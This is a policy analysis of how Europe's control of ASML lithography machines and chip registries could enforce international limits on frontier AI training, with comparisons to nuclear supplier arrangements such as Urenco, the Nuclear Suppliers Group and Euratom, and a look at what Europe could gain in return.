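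In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a looser arrangement focused on the newest AI chips. An International AI Agency would set safety rules for frontier developers and check that each country enforced them. Members of the Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of these chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. A country that later met the rules could buy chips again.

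The agreement would build on existing export controls. Members would first give each chip an identity number and record its transfers in a registry, which could begin with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. They would then add random audits and make the last registered holder responsible for a missing chip. Later chips might contain hardware that confirms their location or disables them unless they receive regular approval.

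| | MIRI's draft | Secure Chips Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large training runs | Banned, with a few exceptions | Allowed under safety rules |
| Who leads | The United States and China | The United States and its allies |
| Main objects of control | Chips, equipment and research | The newest AI chips |
| Role of ASML's machines | Each sale needs the Council's consent | Export controls stop outsiders from making their own chips |

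Belfield's penalty would take effect sooner than a refusal to supply lithography machines. He argues that AI chips are hard to stockpile because new generations quickly make them obsolete, so a developer that cannot buy the latest ones soon falls behind. ASML would matter mainly as a backstop, because a country cut off from foreign chips would try to build its own fabs.

The Netherlands would have more influence in Belfield's design. He counts it as one of five suppliers that must take part in the agreement, along with the United States, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. But he expects the AI agency to begin without China, which could gain access to chips later if it gave verifiable assurances. MIRI's draft is a better guide if Washington and Beijing have both accepted limits.

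### A violation from delivery to restoration

Suppose MIRI's draft is in force and a chipmaker in South Korea orders an EUV machine for a fab that makes AI processors. The United States and China consent to the sale. The Dutch minister then issues a licence, on condition that the chipmaker reports the fab's output every quarter and lets inspectors read the machine's exposure log. Chipmakers regard this data as trade secrets and would resist the condition.

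A year after production begins, the fab reports that the machine helped to make 5,000 wafers in one quarter. At 20 EUV exposures per wafer, that should have taken 100,000 exposures, but the log records 140,000. The extra 40,000 would be enough for 2,000 more wafers, or about 90,000 processors if each wafer holds 45 good ones. The discrepancy is a reason to ask questions but does not prove a breach, because the fab might have run test wafers or printed phone chips that it did not have to report.

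The United States notifies South Korea, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. South Korea's explanation leaves most of the wafers unaccounted for, so the United States requests a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The United States and China approve the request, and South Korea has to open the fab within 24 hours. South Korea and the United States have both accepted the inspectors, who compare the fab's records with the chip register. Test wafers explain a third of the gap, but 60,000 processors have left the fab without being entered in the register.

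| Step | Who decides | Deadline in MIRI's draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery | The Council consents, then the Dutch minister licenses | None |
| Complaint | Any party | Explanation within 5 days |
| Inspection | The Council | Access within 24 hours of its decision |
| Finding | The Council | None |
| Suspension | The Council calls for sanctions, then the Dutch minister acts | None |
| Restoration | Unclear | None |

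All this could take less than two weeks if the two governments agreed quickly. The Council then finds South Korea in breach. It can demand closer monitoring, require South Korea to hand over hardware, and call for sanctions. The missing processors are the most urgent problem. If each is as fast as Nvidia's H100, 60,000 of them could reach the draft's training limit in under five hours, and withholding ASML's parts would not slow them down. The suspension pressures South Korea to find the processors and makes the chipmaker less likely to divert more.

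The Dutch minister stops new machines and upgrades for the chipmaker, then spare parts a month later. He would probably need a new law to recall ASML's engineers as well, and the Netherlands would have to pass it before the treaty took effect.

After four months the South Korean police find the processors in an undeclared data centre. Inspectors count them, the chipmaker accepts a permanent inspection team, and the minister restores the licences. MIRI's draft has a rule for ending what it calls Protective Actions, which range from sabotage to military strikes, but none for ending sanctions. The Council should therefore publish its conditions for restoring supply on the day of the suspension, because South Korea would have less reason to cooperate without them.

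### What a wrong finding would cost

Inspectors might misread the records and trigger a mistaken suspension. If that put ten EUV machines out of action for three months, the chipmaker would lose 74,000 wafers, at 29,600 wafers per machine each year. If the wafers sell for $20,000 each, that is about $1.5 billion in sales, not counting losses to customers waiting for the chips. ASML's other customers would also start hoarding parts.

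The chipmaker might sue in the Netherlands, and the minister might not have seen the evidence. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body passes everything it learns to the United States and China, but other governments receive only what the Council considers appropriate. A Dutch court would want more than a statement that two foreign governments had found a violation, so the treaty should entitle the supplying country to the inspectors' report before it has to act. It should also say who compensates the chipmaker for a mistake.

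A politically motivated finding is harder to guard against. The need for consensus protects South Korea from a false accusation by Washington or Beijing alone, but the two might agree for bad reasons. Each has a memory maker, Micron in the United States and CXMT in China, that would gain customers if South Korea's Samsung or SK Hynix lost its supply of parts. The Dutch minister could prevent this abuse if he had the power to reject findings, but other countries might then suspect him of protecting ASML's customers. A reasonable compromise would let him delay a suspension for a few weeks while independent experts reviewed the evidence.

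### When the United States or China breaks the rules

If inspectors suspected a fab in Arizona instead, the United States could veto the inspection and any finding against it. China could do the same for a fab in Shanghai. The draft is weaker here than the Chemical Weapons Convention, one of its models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that a member of that convention has no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although no country has yet used the procedure.

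The rule on equipment partly makes up for this. Since every sale needs the consent of both Council members, China could block the next EUV machine for Arizona without proving anything, and the United States could likewise stop deliveries to Shanghai. The Netherlands would enforce the refusal by withholding the licence, and the treaty would give it legal grounds to do so. But the rule would let China decide whether American fabs could expand. Congress, which has been considering a bill to restrict even the repair of Chinese fabs' machines, would be very reluctant to accept that.

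Article VI forbids unauthorised sales but does not require anyone to sell, so the Netherlands could also withhold a machine on its own. It would then face much the same retaliation as it would for an embargo without a treaty. European enforcement would therefore be weaker against the two countries whose compliance matters most than against smaller ones.

### Machines as a reward

Offering supply can also persuade countries to join the agreement and stay in it. Scher and colleagues regard permission to make and own AI chips as a benefit of membership, since countries outside the agreement would have to do without. The offer would matter most to China, which has never received an EUV machine and may soon lose repair service for its DUV machines.

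With renewed access, Chinese fabs could keep their existing machines running, replace worn-out ones and eventually use EUV. They would then need fewer passes per layer and waste fewer chips. Phone and car makers would benefit along with AI companies, so Beijing could present the agreement at home as an economic gain.

China might have to give up a lot in return. Article VIII's restriction on fabrication research would probably cover the EUV prototype in Shenzhen and might cover China's new immersion machines. ASML's supply could compensate Beijing for stopping that work. China would then remain dependent on ASML, which would make the reward safer for everyone else. But Beijing has spent two decades trying to escape this dependence, and it would probably keep some of the research going in case the supply stopped.

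Supplying China with EUV machines would make it easier for China to leave the agreement. Patel estimates that printing a gigawatt's worth of AI chips per year takes 3.4 machines, so ten could print almost 3 gigawatts' worth every year. Three gigawatts of finished chips, supplied instead, would wear out after perhaps six years, whereas China could keep the machines for decades and take them apart to learn how to build its own.

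Under Article XV of the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, a country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, send its AI chips and chipmaking equipment abroad or make them permanently unusable. China could refuse. ASML might then withdraw its engineers or, if it can, disable the machines remotely, but China would keep the AI chips it had already made. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and that sanctions failed to stop its weapons programme.

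Rewards that run out are safer, so the Council could begin with finished chips and repairs for China's existing DUV machines, then allow new immersion machines after some years of good inspections, and leave EUV machines until last. Repairs would work particularly well because China would need them every few months, though ASML would have to limit deliveries of parts to prevent stockpiling. Europe could not promise all of this alone, because the United States could block EUV machines and, under the MATCH Act, many of the repairs.

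### Does ASML know where its machines are?

A 2026 dispute gives some idea of how ASML's records would serve as evidence. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. After a meeting with Lutnick in April, ASML circulated a document in Washington denying the claim. Bloomberg made the dispute public in June.

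TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026) describes the document. ASML counted 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 that customers had retired, none of them in China. ASML said it could automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity", and that customers could not move a machine without its help. Casteels also reports ASML's claim that it can account for every installed machine through the data the machines send back.

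American officials, speaking anonymously, accused ASML of exporting equipment specifically related to EUV, including special transport equipment, but would not provide documents. They did not claim to have proof of a working machine in China. ASML's denial covered parts as well as whole machines, according to IO+'s *ASML denies selling advanced chip machine to China* (2026). Verdict's *ASML asserts compliance with China export controls on EUV machines* adds that the Commerce Department would not say whether it had evidence, and that it was unclear what information would settle the matter.

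ASML's data are good evidence that no working machine has disappeared. Disconnecting a machine would raise an alarm, and a thief would then have to move 180 tons of delicate equipment, reassemble it without ASML's help and keep it running without ASML's parts. Outsiders can also compare the total of 340 machines with ASML's published sales.

The data that machines send are much weaker evidence about parts. A retired machine presumably sends no data, so someone has to check that it is still in storage or that its owner has destroyed it. These checks matter because China's prototype contains parts from older ASML machines. An interrupted connection is also ambiguous, since the machine may just be undergoing maintenance.

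Neither side could convince the other, partly because ASML was both the accused and the keeper of the records, and partly because ASML could not answer evidence it had not seen. Treaty inspectors could deal with both problems. They could read the serial numbers of all 314 machines once a year by checking about six a week, and many of the machines are side by side in the same fabs. They could also track mirrors, light sources and other major parts after a machine retires. A government that suspected a diversion would have to show the inspectors its intelligence in confidence, or they would close the case.

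### What lithography control misses

Even perfect records of every EUV machine would not cover the chips that fabs had already made. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China. Connected in one data centre, 100,000 H100s could reach the training limit in MIRI's draft agreement in less than three hours. Inspectors, electricity companies and intelligence services would have to find these chips. The draft therefore requires countries to declare, within 120 days, every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

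Software research is even harder to detect. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind two leading language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that researchers had developed about half of those methods with the computing power of fewer than eight H100s. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world. But researchers need more chips to confirm that an idea works in a large model, so inspectors would be more likely to catch them at that stage.

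Unrestricted research would gradually weaken the training limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls each year to a third of what it was. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that their draft leaves unmonitored, would take about two years to reach the training limit. If research continued at its past pace for two years, the same cluster could then match that result in 81 days, using a ninth of the computing power. Their draft therefore restricts research as well as chips, and Europe's control of lithography would not help enforce the restrictions on research.

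Fabs that use older machines are another gap in enforcement. Chinese fabs make AI chips with ASML's DUV machines, and ASML knows most about the machines it still services. A ban on servicing would remove engineers who regularly see inside those fabs, so the MATCH Act might reduce Chinese chip output but make a later agreement harder to verify.

### The other suppliers

Scher and colleagues suggest starting with the factories that make processors and memory and those that assemble the finished chips, and monitoring EUV machines as a key input. Those factories can tell inspectors what they made and who bought it, which ASML cannot. The Netherlands would therefore need many partners:

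| Supplier | Where | What it could withhold or disclose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zeiss and Trumpf | Germany | Mirrors and lasers for EUV machines |
| ASML's San Diego division | United States | EUV light sources |
| Nikon | Japan | DUV immersion machines |
| Photoresist makers | Mainly Japan | The light-sensitive film that every fab uses |
| SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea and the United States | Memory for AI processors |
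| TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC | Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and China | Processors and production records |
| Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA | United States (Siemens EDA has a German owner) | Software for designing chips |
| Shanghai Aishengna | China | Chinese DUV immersion machines |

Scher adds the companies that make chip-design software because engineers need it to design an advanced chip. These companies could refuse customers working on prohibited designs, and fabs could check the designs they receive.

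China's cooperation as a supplier may matter most. Neither ASML nor the Dutch government would know where Shanghai Aishengna's immersion machines went. China would have to register and license them as strictly as the Netherlands does ASML's, and let foreign inspectors check that it does. Otherwise a country that could no longer buy from ASML could eventually buy from Shanghai Aishengna.

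## What status did suppliers without nuclear weapons obtain?

Some states that gave up nuclear weapons have considerable power over the nuclear industry. They can veto exports of enrichment technology or changes to common trade rules, and several sit almost permanently on the board that judges whether other states are cheating. Equivalent powers in an AI agreement would count as holder-like status. But these states rarely obtained their power just by supplying something. They also needed advanced technology of their own, powerful allies, or a signature that other states badly wanted.

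| Case | Right obtained | What the states gave | Main explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urenco, 1970 | Equal shares and a veto for the Netherlands and West Germany | Inspections and joint control of exports | Their own technology |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, from 1975 | A veto over common export rules | Sales that break those rules | Supplier power at first, then alliance politics |
| IAEA board, from 1957 | Near-permanent seats for technically advanced states | Little beyond the duties of other members | Technology and region |
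| Euratom safeguards, 1973 | European inspectors alongside the IAEA's | Ratification of the NPT | The value of West Germany's signature |

### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, allows five states to have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested one before 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire them and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its nuclear material, under arrangements called safeguards. In return, these states keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Many of them insisted on this provision, according to *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, a history of the IAEA's board (Mayhew 2026). The five promise to negotiate on disarmament and not to pass on their weapons. The treaty also forbids members to export nuclear material,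 or equipment for processing it, to states without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply. Any member that sells these goods therefore helps enforce the treaty by controlling supply, whether or not it has nuclear weapons.

### Equal partners in Urenco

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most reactors need fuel with 3–5% of that isotope, and a bomb needs around 90%. Gas centrifuges raise the percentage by spinning uranium gas at very high speed, and the same machines can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. The NPT still lets any member enrich uranium for peaceful purposes under inspection.

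Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany each developed centrifuges in the 1960s. On 4 March 1970 they signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo to develop the technology together through what became the company Urenco. Britain had nuclear weapons, and the other two had promised to do without them.

The treaty, published by Her Majesty's Stationery Office as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), gives each country the right to an equal share in the joint companies. A committee with one representative from each government supervises the companies and takes every decision unanimously. It approves the sites of major plants and decides whether the companies may export centrifuges or enriched uranium, or license the technology, outside the three countries. The Netherlands can therefore stop Britain, a nuclear-weapon state, from selling a Urenco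 centrifuge abroad.

Each country also obtained assured access to fuel. The companies must fill orders from customers in that country, even if they have to build a new plant, as long as the country provides any extra finance that the companies and the other partners don't.

In exchange, the partners gave up the right to sell centrifuge enrichment on their own. They accepted inspections and promised that the technology would not help any non-nuclear state, including themselves, get a bomb. The joint companies may not make weapons-grade uranium for anyone's weapons, which limits Britain too. A partner can leave with a year's notice, but its duties on secrecy and weapons continue until the partners agree on new ones.

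The Dutch and the Germans obtained equal status mainly because they had working technology to contribute. They had little power as suppliers in 1970, when the United States dominated the enrichment market. Alliance politics affected where plants were built. The anti-nuclear group WISE International says the German pilot plant went to the Netherlands "for political reasons". West Germany did not open an enrichment plant on its own soil until 1985.

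A veto over a joint business is difficult to use against the other partners, as the Netherlands found in 1978 over a contract to supply enriched uranium to Brazil. The Dutch parliament wanted strict international control of the plutonium that Brazil's reactors would produce. The Netherlands' partners, Britain and West Germany, wanted the sale, and the Dutch government eventually accepted weaker assurances than parliament had asked for.

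Urenco later gave its founders influence over other nuclear-weapon states. In 1992 the United States signed the Treaty of Washington with the three founding governments to bring Urenco's technology to America. The treaty, as reproduced in *URENCO Vertrag von Washington* (2012), limits the enriched uranium to "peaceful non-explosive purposes only". American officials have taken this to rule out using Urenco's fuel to make tritium, a gas that increases the power of nuclear warheads, so the government has had to find other uranium for that purpose. France signed a similar agreement, the Treaty of Cardiff, in 2005. According to the text published by the UK government, the French company Areva intends to use the centrifuges for purposes other than weapons.

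Supplier power explains these two treaties well. The United States had abandoned its own centrifuge programme in 1985, and Areva wanted to replace an old plant that used about 50 times as much electricity as a centrifuge plant. Two states without nuclear weapons helped set conditions on how nuclear-armed states could use the centrifuges. But the conditions apply only to Urenco's technology, and neither treaty limits the American or French arsenal.

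### How A. Q. Khan took the centrifuge to Pakistan

The Almelo partners also had to keep their technology secret, and the Netherlands failed badly. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam laboratory that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. Two years later he spent about two weeks at the Almelo plant helping to translate German documents on an advanced centrifuge, though he was not cleared to see them. A colleague, Frits Veerman, reported his suspicions about Khan. The laboratory moved Khan to less sensitive work in 1975, but that December he left for Pakistan with centrifuge designs and a list of companies that made the parts.

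Pakistan built its enrichment programme on this knowledge and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court sentenced Khan in absentia to four years in prison in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because prosecutors had not served the summons properly.

The United States may share responsibility for the failure. Ruud Lubbers, who was economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had twice asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan because it wanted to follow his activities. If he was right, the Netherlands put its ally's intelligence interests ahead of its own duty as a supplier. However, Lubbers had a motive to spread the blame, and the Dutch had given Khan access before the CIA could have made any request.

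The Netherlands kept its share and its veto. The Treaty of Almelo has no procedure for expelling a partner, and Britain and West Germany still needed the Dutch plant. A supplier can therefore keep its formal status after a serious failure, which gives other states less protection.

ASML has a similar problem, since former employees have helped build China's EUV prototype. But a centrifuge is much easier to copy than an EUV machine. Pakistan was able to buy many of the parts from European companies and build thousands of fairly small machines.

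### A veto in the Nuclear Suppliers Group

Khan's buyers took advantage of gaps in national export rules. Many parts needed no licence, and if a company in one country refused an order, a company in another might accept it.

Suppliers had begun to coordinate before he left. Between 1971 and 1974, according to a paper for the United Nations (2015), 15 actual or potential suppliers met in Vienna and agreed which exports should require safeguards under the NPT. Their chairman, Claude Zangger, was a professor from Switzerland, a country without nuclear weapons. The talks turned a vague article of the treaty into a usable export list, though the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) notes that the committee's decisions did not legally bind its members.

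India's nuclear test in 1974 showed that the list was not enough. India had extracted the plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. Seven major suppliers started meeting in London the following year (Reitmann 2025, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*). Canada, Japan and West Germany were among them. The founders also wanted to include France, which sold nuclear technology but had not joined the NPT.

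The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members, only five of which have nuclear weapons. The members adopt all their rules by consensus, so each of the other 43 has a veto. New members also need everyone's consent and must accept the guidelines in full, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The group's own FAQs describe it as having no treaty behind it. Each government still decides on its own licences, but a government considering a sale that another member has refused will consult that member first.

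In return, members give up business. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* explains that members should not engage in nuclear trade with governments that refuse inspections. In 1975, West Germany agreed to sell Brazil reactors, enrichment technology and reprocessing technology. Two years later, under American pressure, it announced that it would license no more exports of reprocessing plants.

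The first members got in because they could have undermined the rules from outside. Supplier power explains much less about why later members got in, since some, like Cyprus, have hardly any nuclear industry. It also explains little about who prevails when members disagree.

In 2008 the United States asked the group to let members sell nuclear goods to India, although India had nuclear weapons and allowed inspections at only some of its facilities. Six states without nuclear weapons, including the Netherlands, demanded stricter conditions. Any one of them could have blocked the exemption, but they gave way within weeks under heavy American lobbying. India's promises included keeping its moratorium on nuclear tests and opening its civilian facilities to inspection.

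India then applied to join the group, but China has opposed its entry since 2016, and India is still not a member. The Netherlands has the same formal veto as China, but China would risk less by using it against Washington.

A veto is more useful to small states for protecting existing rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) expected the need for consensus to deter attempts to weaken the rules, at least in the short term, even if suppliers put their national interests first. But a veto cannot make members apply the rules honestly. Russia and China have both relied on disputed exceptions to supply India and Pakistan, and Reitmann reports that members now share less information because they see each other as rivals.

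### Seats on the IAEA's board

The IAEA's board has 35 members. If inspectors find that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, the board can report it to the UN Security Council. Under the IAEA's statute, each member has one vote and most decisions need only a simple majority. The United States cannot veto a board finding against an ally, although it could under MIRI's draft AI treaty. It can still block any action in the Security Council.

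Some states get a seat on the International Atomic Energy Agency's board because of their technology. Each year the outgoing board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", including uranium production, and adds the most advanced member from each region not represented among those ten. In practice this fills 13 seats, and the annual conference of all members elects the other 22.

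States without nuclear weapons held technology seats from the start. Of the ten states that received these seats in 1957, only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had tested a bomb. After a reform in 1973 there were 12 technology seats, and eight went to states other than the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the NPT, including Canada, Japan, Italy and West Germany. Pakistan had proposed in 1969 that any permanent seats should go only to nuclear-weapon states, but found little support.

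Holding one of these seats requires little of a state beyond paying its dues and accepting much the same safeguards as other members, so the seat is more a recognition of expertise than a reward for restraint. An American delegate admitted in 1969 that the designated states were permanent members in all but name.

Raw material gave a country a weaker claim to a board seat than technology did. In 1956 Belgium, whose colony in the Congo had supplied uranium for the first atomic bombs, argued that producers deserved representation "as a right". The founders reserved two seats for Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal to share in rotation. Belgium stayed in the rotation after the Congo became independent in 1960, but the 1973 reform abolished the producers' seats. Neither Belgium nor the Netherlands, by then a partner in Urenco, was on the board that took office that autumn.

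Kazakhstan's experience is even less encouraging for suppliers. It mines roughly 40% of the world's uranium, yet for about 30 years it could not stand for election to the board because no regional group would admit it. The Far East group accepted it only after it nominated itself for a seat in 2025. China, by contrast, obtained a designated seat in 1984, the year it joined, and the board approved the necessary amendment without discussion.

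Mayhew's history also shows how hard it is to correct an omission later. In 1999 members agreed to enlarge the board to 43, but the amendment takes effect only once two-thirds of them accept it. By 2025 the amendment had 68 acceptances and needed 120, a threshold that rises as more states join.

### Europe's own inspectors

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, had been inspecting its members' civil nuclear material since around 1960. Its members without nuclear weapons did not want the IAEA to replace or duplicate this system. They worried about the cost and the risk to industrial secrets, and about unequal treatment, since France was in Euratom but outside the NPT.

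The NPT allows states to negotiate safeguards as a group, and the Euratom states did so. They delayed ratification until they had an acceptable agreement with the IAEA, which they signed in April 1973. The agreement lets Euratom continue its inspections and requires the IAEA to take account of how well those inspections work. IAEA inspectors can often observe a Euratom inspection instead of carrying out their own, but they can also take independent measurements. West Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, Italy and Luxembourg then ratified the NPT together in May 1975.

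The Treaty of Almelo had anticipated this arrangement. It lists Euratom's procedures first among the safeguards for Urenco, then any that the partners might agree with the IAEA. It also leaves Dutch and German duties under the Euratom treaty unchanged.

Alliance politics explains most of this result. The Soviet Union wanted the NPT largely to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons, and the United States wanted a treaty that would not damage European integration. Both needed a West German signature, so the Euratom states could ask for concessions in return. Exports of nuclear goods added little to this leverage. Japan, another American ally with an advanced nuclear industry, demanded equal treatment before it ratified the NPT in 1976, and got a similar arrangement.

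### How far does the comparison with ASML hold?

An AI agreement might leave restrained states less freedom than the NPT does. The Netherlands agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons but kept its nuclear fuel industry, and with it much of the knowledge needed to make a bomb. An AI agreement might ban restrained states from training frontier models at all. Europe could still make lithography machines and run existing models, but it would gain little experience of training frontier models, so its officials might struggle to judge whether a developer was cheating.

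West Germany also had more to withhold than Europe does today, because other governments believed that it could build nuclear weapons and feared that it would. Europe is so far behind in AI that its promise not to build frontier systems is worth less to Washington and Beijing, so more of its leverage would have to come from ASML.

ASML has a stronger position in its market than most nuclear suppliers. Belfield cites a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. Nuclear suppliers needed a group because buyers could buy elsewhere. The Dutch government can already stop any EUV sale that needs its licence, so a veto in a similar group would add little to its power over those machines. The main benefit of joining would be support from other suppliers if Washington or Beijing retaliated.

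The United States once had something closer to ASML's monopoly, providing nearly all the uranium enrichment in the non-communist world in the early 1970s. In 1974 it stopped taking new orders because its plants had no spare capacity, and customers turned to Urenco, the Soviet Union and a French-led consortium. Doubts about American fuel supplies helped push Brazil towards the deal with West Germany. The United States lost much of the market within about a decade, although it had not meant to punish anyone. ASML's customers would have the same reason to look elsewhere after an embargo, but they would need longer to find a substitute.

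Nuclear fuel also runs out. A large reactor needs about 120 tonnes of separative work, the unit of enrichment, each year, so the first 350 tonnes of annual capacity planned under the Treaty of Almelo could supply about three reactors. A reactor that refuels every 18 months would miss at least one refuelling during a two-year halt in deliveries, and would have to reduce power or shut down once its stocks were gone. A fab that gets no new EUV machines can keep printing chips with the ones it has, so ASML's spare parts and repairs resemble nuclear fuel more closely than its machines do.

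An EUV machine has more in common with a centrifuge, which also runs for many years after delivery. Urenco's founding governments had the United States and France sign treaties on peaceful use before the technology arrived, rather than relying on the threat of stopping later deliveries. Areva received its centrifuges as sealed units, without access to the design. ASML's customers also depend on a supplier that withholds its most important knowledge, but the EUV machines already in use arrived without a comparable treaty on AI.

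## What could Europe ask for in return, and would the deal hold?

Europe could ask for guaranteed access to the best AI models, a share of the world's computing capacity, a vote on the limits on AI, a place on inspection teams and permission for some frontier work of its own. It could probably get some of these by offering repairs, machine records and reliable enforcement. Keeping them would be harder, because Washington can cut off access to a model within hours, while fabs would go on using the machines ASML had already delivered.

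### Five rights and what Europe could offer for them

Negotiators could grant the parts of holder-like status one at a time.

Assured access would mean European customers get the holders' best models on the same day, in the same version and at the same price as American customers. A guaranteed share of computing capacity would let them run those models when chips are scarce. If an agreement capped the world's AI chips at 100 gigawatts, a 15% share would be 15 gigawatts, and any increase for Europe would come out of another country's share.

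A vote would let Europe help decide whether to raise, lower or abolish the limits, a decision that MIRI's draft treaty leaves to the United States and China. A role in inspection would put Europeans on the inspection teams and let the Dutch minister see the evidence before he had to act on it. Permission for monitored frontier work would let a European laboratory train models up to the ceiling with inspectors present, so Europe would keep enough expertise to judge what the holders were doing. The obvious candidate is Mistral. ASML became its largest shareholder in 2025 and owns about 11% of it, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026).

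The table pairs each right with something Europe could offer and ranks the pairs from 1 (best) to 5. Reversibility is how easily both sides could take back their part if the deal broke down. The ranks are rough judgements.

| Right for Europe | What Europe could offer | Value to Europe | Ease of checking | Reversibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assured access to frontier models | Repairs and parts for the fabs that make the holders' chips | 1 | 4 | 1 |
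| A vote on limits and their removal | A binding duty to withhold machines from violators | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| A guaranteed share of computing capacity | Sites, electricity and fast permits for data centres | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| A role in inspection | ASML's machine records and technical staff | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Monitored frontier work | A promise to build no other frontier AI | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Access in exchange for repairs is the best deal to start with, because either side could stop within days and neither would have permanently given up much. Access is hard to check, though. European testers could compare their version of a model with the one American customers use, but not with a better model that the developer kept for itself.

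Frontier work comes last in every column. The holders would have to make sure that the laboratory worked only on the permitted project, and small experiments are very hard to detect. If the deal collapsed, European researchers would keep the knowledge they had gained, which Europe might see as a reason to ask for this right anyway.

Chatham House recommends that middle powers negotiate partnerships with frontier AI companies, trading a specialised capability for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. An episode in June 2026 suggests that a company's guarantee would not be enough.

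### What was assured access worth in June 2026?

On 12 June, the US government issued an export control order requiring Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company switched off both models for all customers to ensure compliance. According to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026), Anthropic could not verify nationality inside shared cloud systems. Anthropic's less capable models remained available.

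The government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could find without one.

Allies had almost no influence on the decision. The Next Web reports that Downing Street asked for a British exemption and was told there was "zero chance". The EU had to negotiate with the White House instead of the company. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's digital chief, argued that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk (Newman 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*).

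Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers on 26 June. GovConWire describes them as American organisations. Commerce lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, after the controls had lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

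The suspension probably did Europe little harm. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still available, that open models were only months behind, and that few European public services depended on the best American models. He expects a longer exclusion to do more damage, especially in cybersecurity, because defenders need strong models to find flaws before attackers do. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, disagreed, saying Europe was better off without models whose safeguards she considered inadequate.

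A guarantee is worth roughly the loss it prevents:

$$\text{yearly value} = \text{chance of a suspension in a year} \times \text{days lost} \times \text{loss per day}$$

Suppose a suspension lasts 18 days, has a one-in-five chance of happening each year, and costs Europe €50 million a day when good substitutes are available. The guarantee would then be worth €180 million a year. If Washington restricted every American model and the daily loss were ten times higher, it would be worth €1.8 billion a year. These figures are invented, but they show why Europe should want a guarantee that covers all American developers.

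If an agreement froze frontier AI, open models would catch up to the capability limit, and access to the frontier models would lose much of its value. If the agreement also banned open models near that limit, Europe would have no substitute and would need guaranteed access more.

The value of a guarantee also depends on its wording and on who gives it. A promise to treat Europeans like Americans would not have helped on 12 June, when Americans lost the models as well, but it would have helped on 26 June, when American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. A contract with Anthropic would have been useless on both dates because the company had to obey the order, so the guarantee has to come from the US government.

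Europe could ask Washington to share its evidence for any suspension within a few days and to let the suspension expire after two weeks unless a joint panel renewed it. The deal could not rule out suspensions altogether, since a restraint agreement should let governments stop a dangerous model.

The closest thing to an existing promise is the declaration of Pax Silica, the American-led group on chip and AI supply chains. The text, quoted by Gizmodo, encourages members to work together on areas including "frontier foundation models" and computing power. The Netherlands had joined by 24 June, when foreigners were still locked out of Anthropic's models, so membership evidently did not exempt the Dutch. In November Washington wanted to widen Pax Silica into an economic security pact. EU governments objected to vague definitions and feared for their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews'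 *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

### When would Washington believe a threat?

Suppose Europe demands assured access and threatens to stop ASML's shipments until the United States grants it. In invented units, the United States would lose 100 from an embargo. Europe would lose 90, with 40 from lost sales and 50 from American retaliation. Access is worth 60 to Europe, and the United States would lose 20 by granting it.

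| Outcome | United States | Europe, if retaliation costs 50 | Europe, if retaliation costs 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No embargo, no access | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Access without an embargo | −20 | +60 | +60 |
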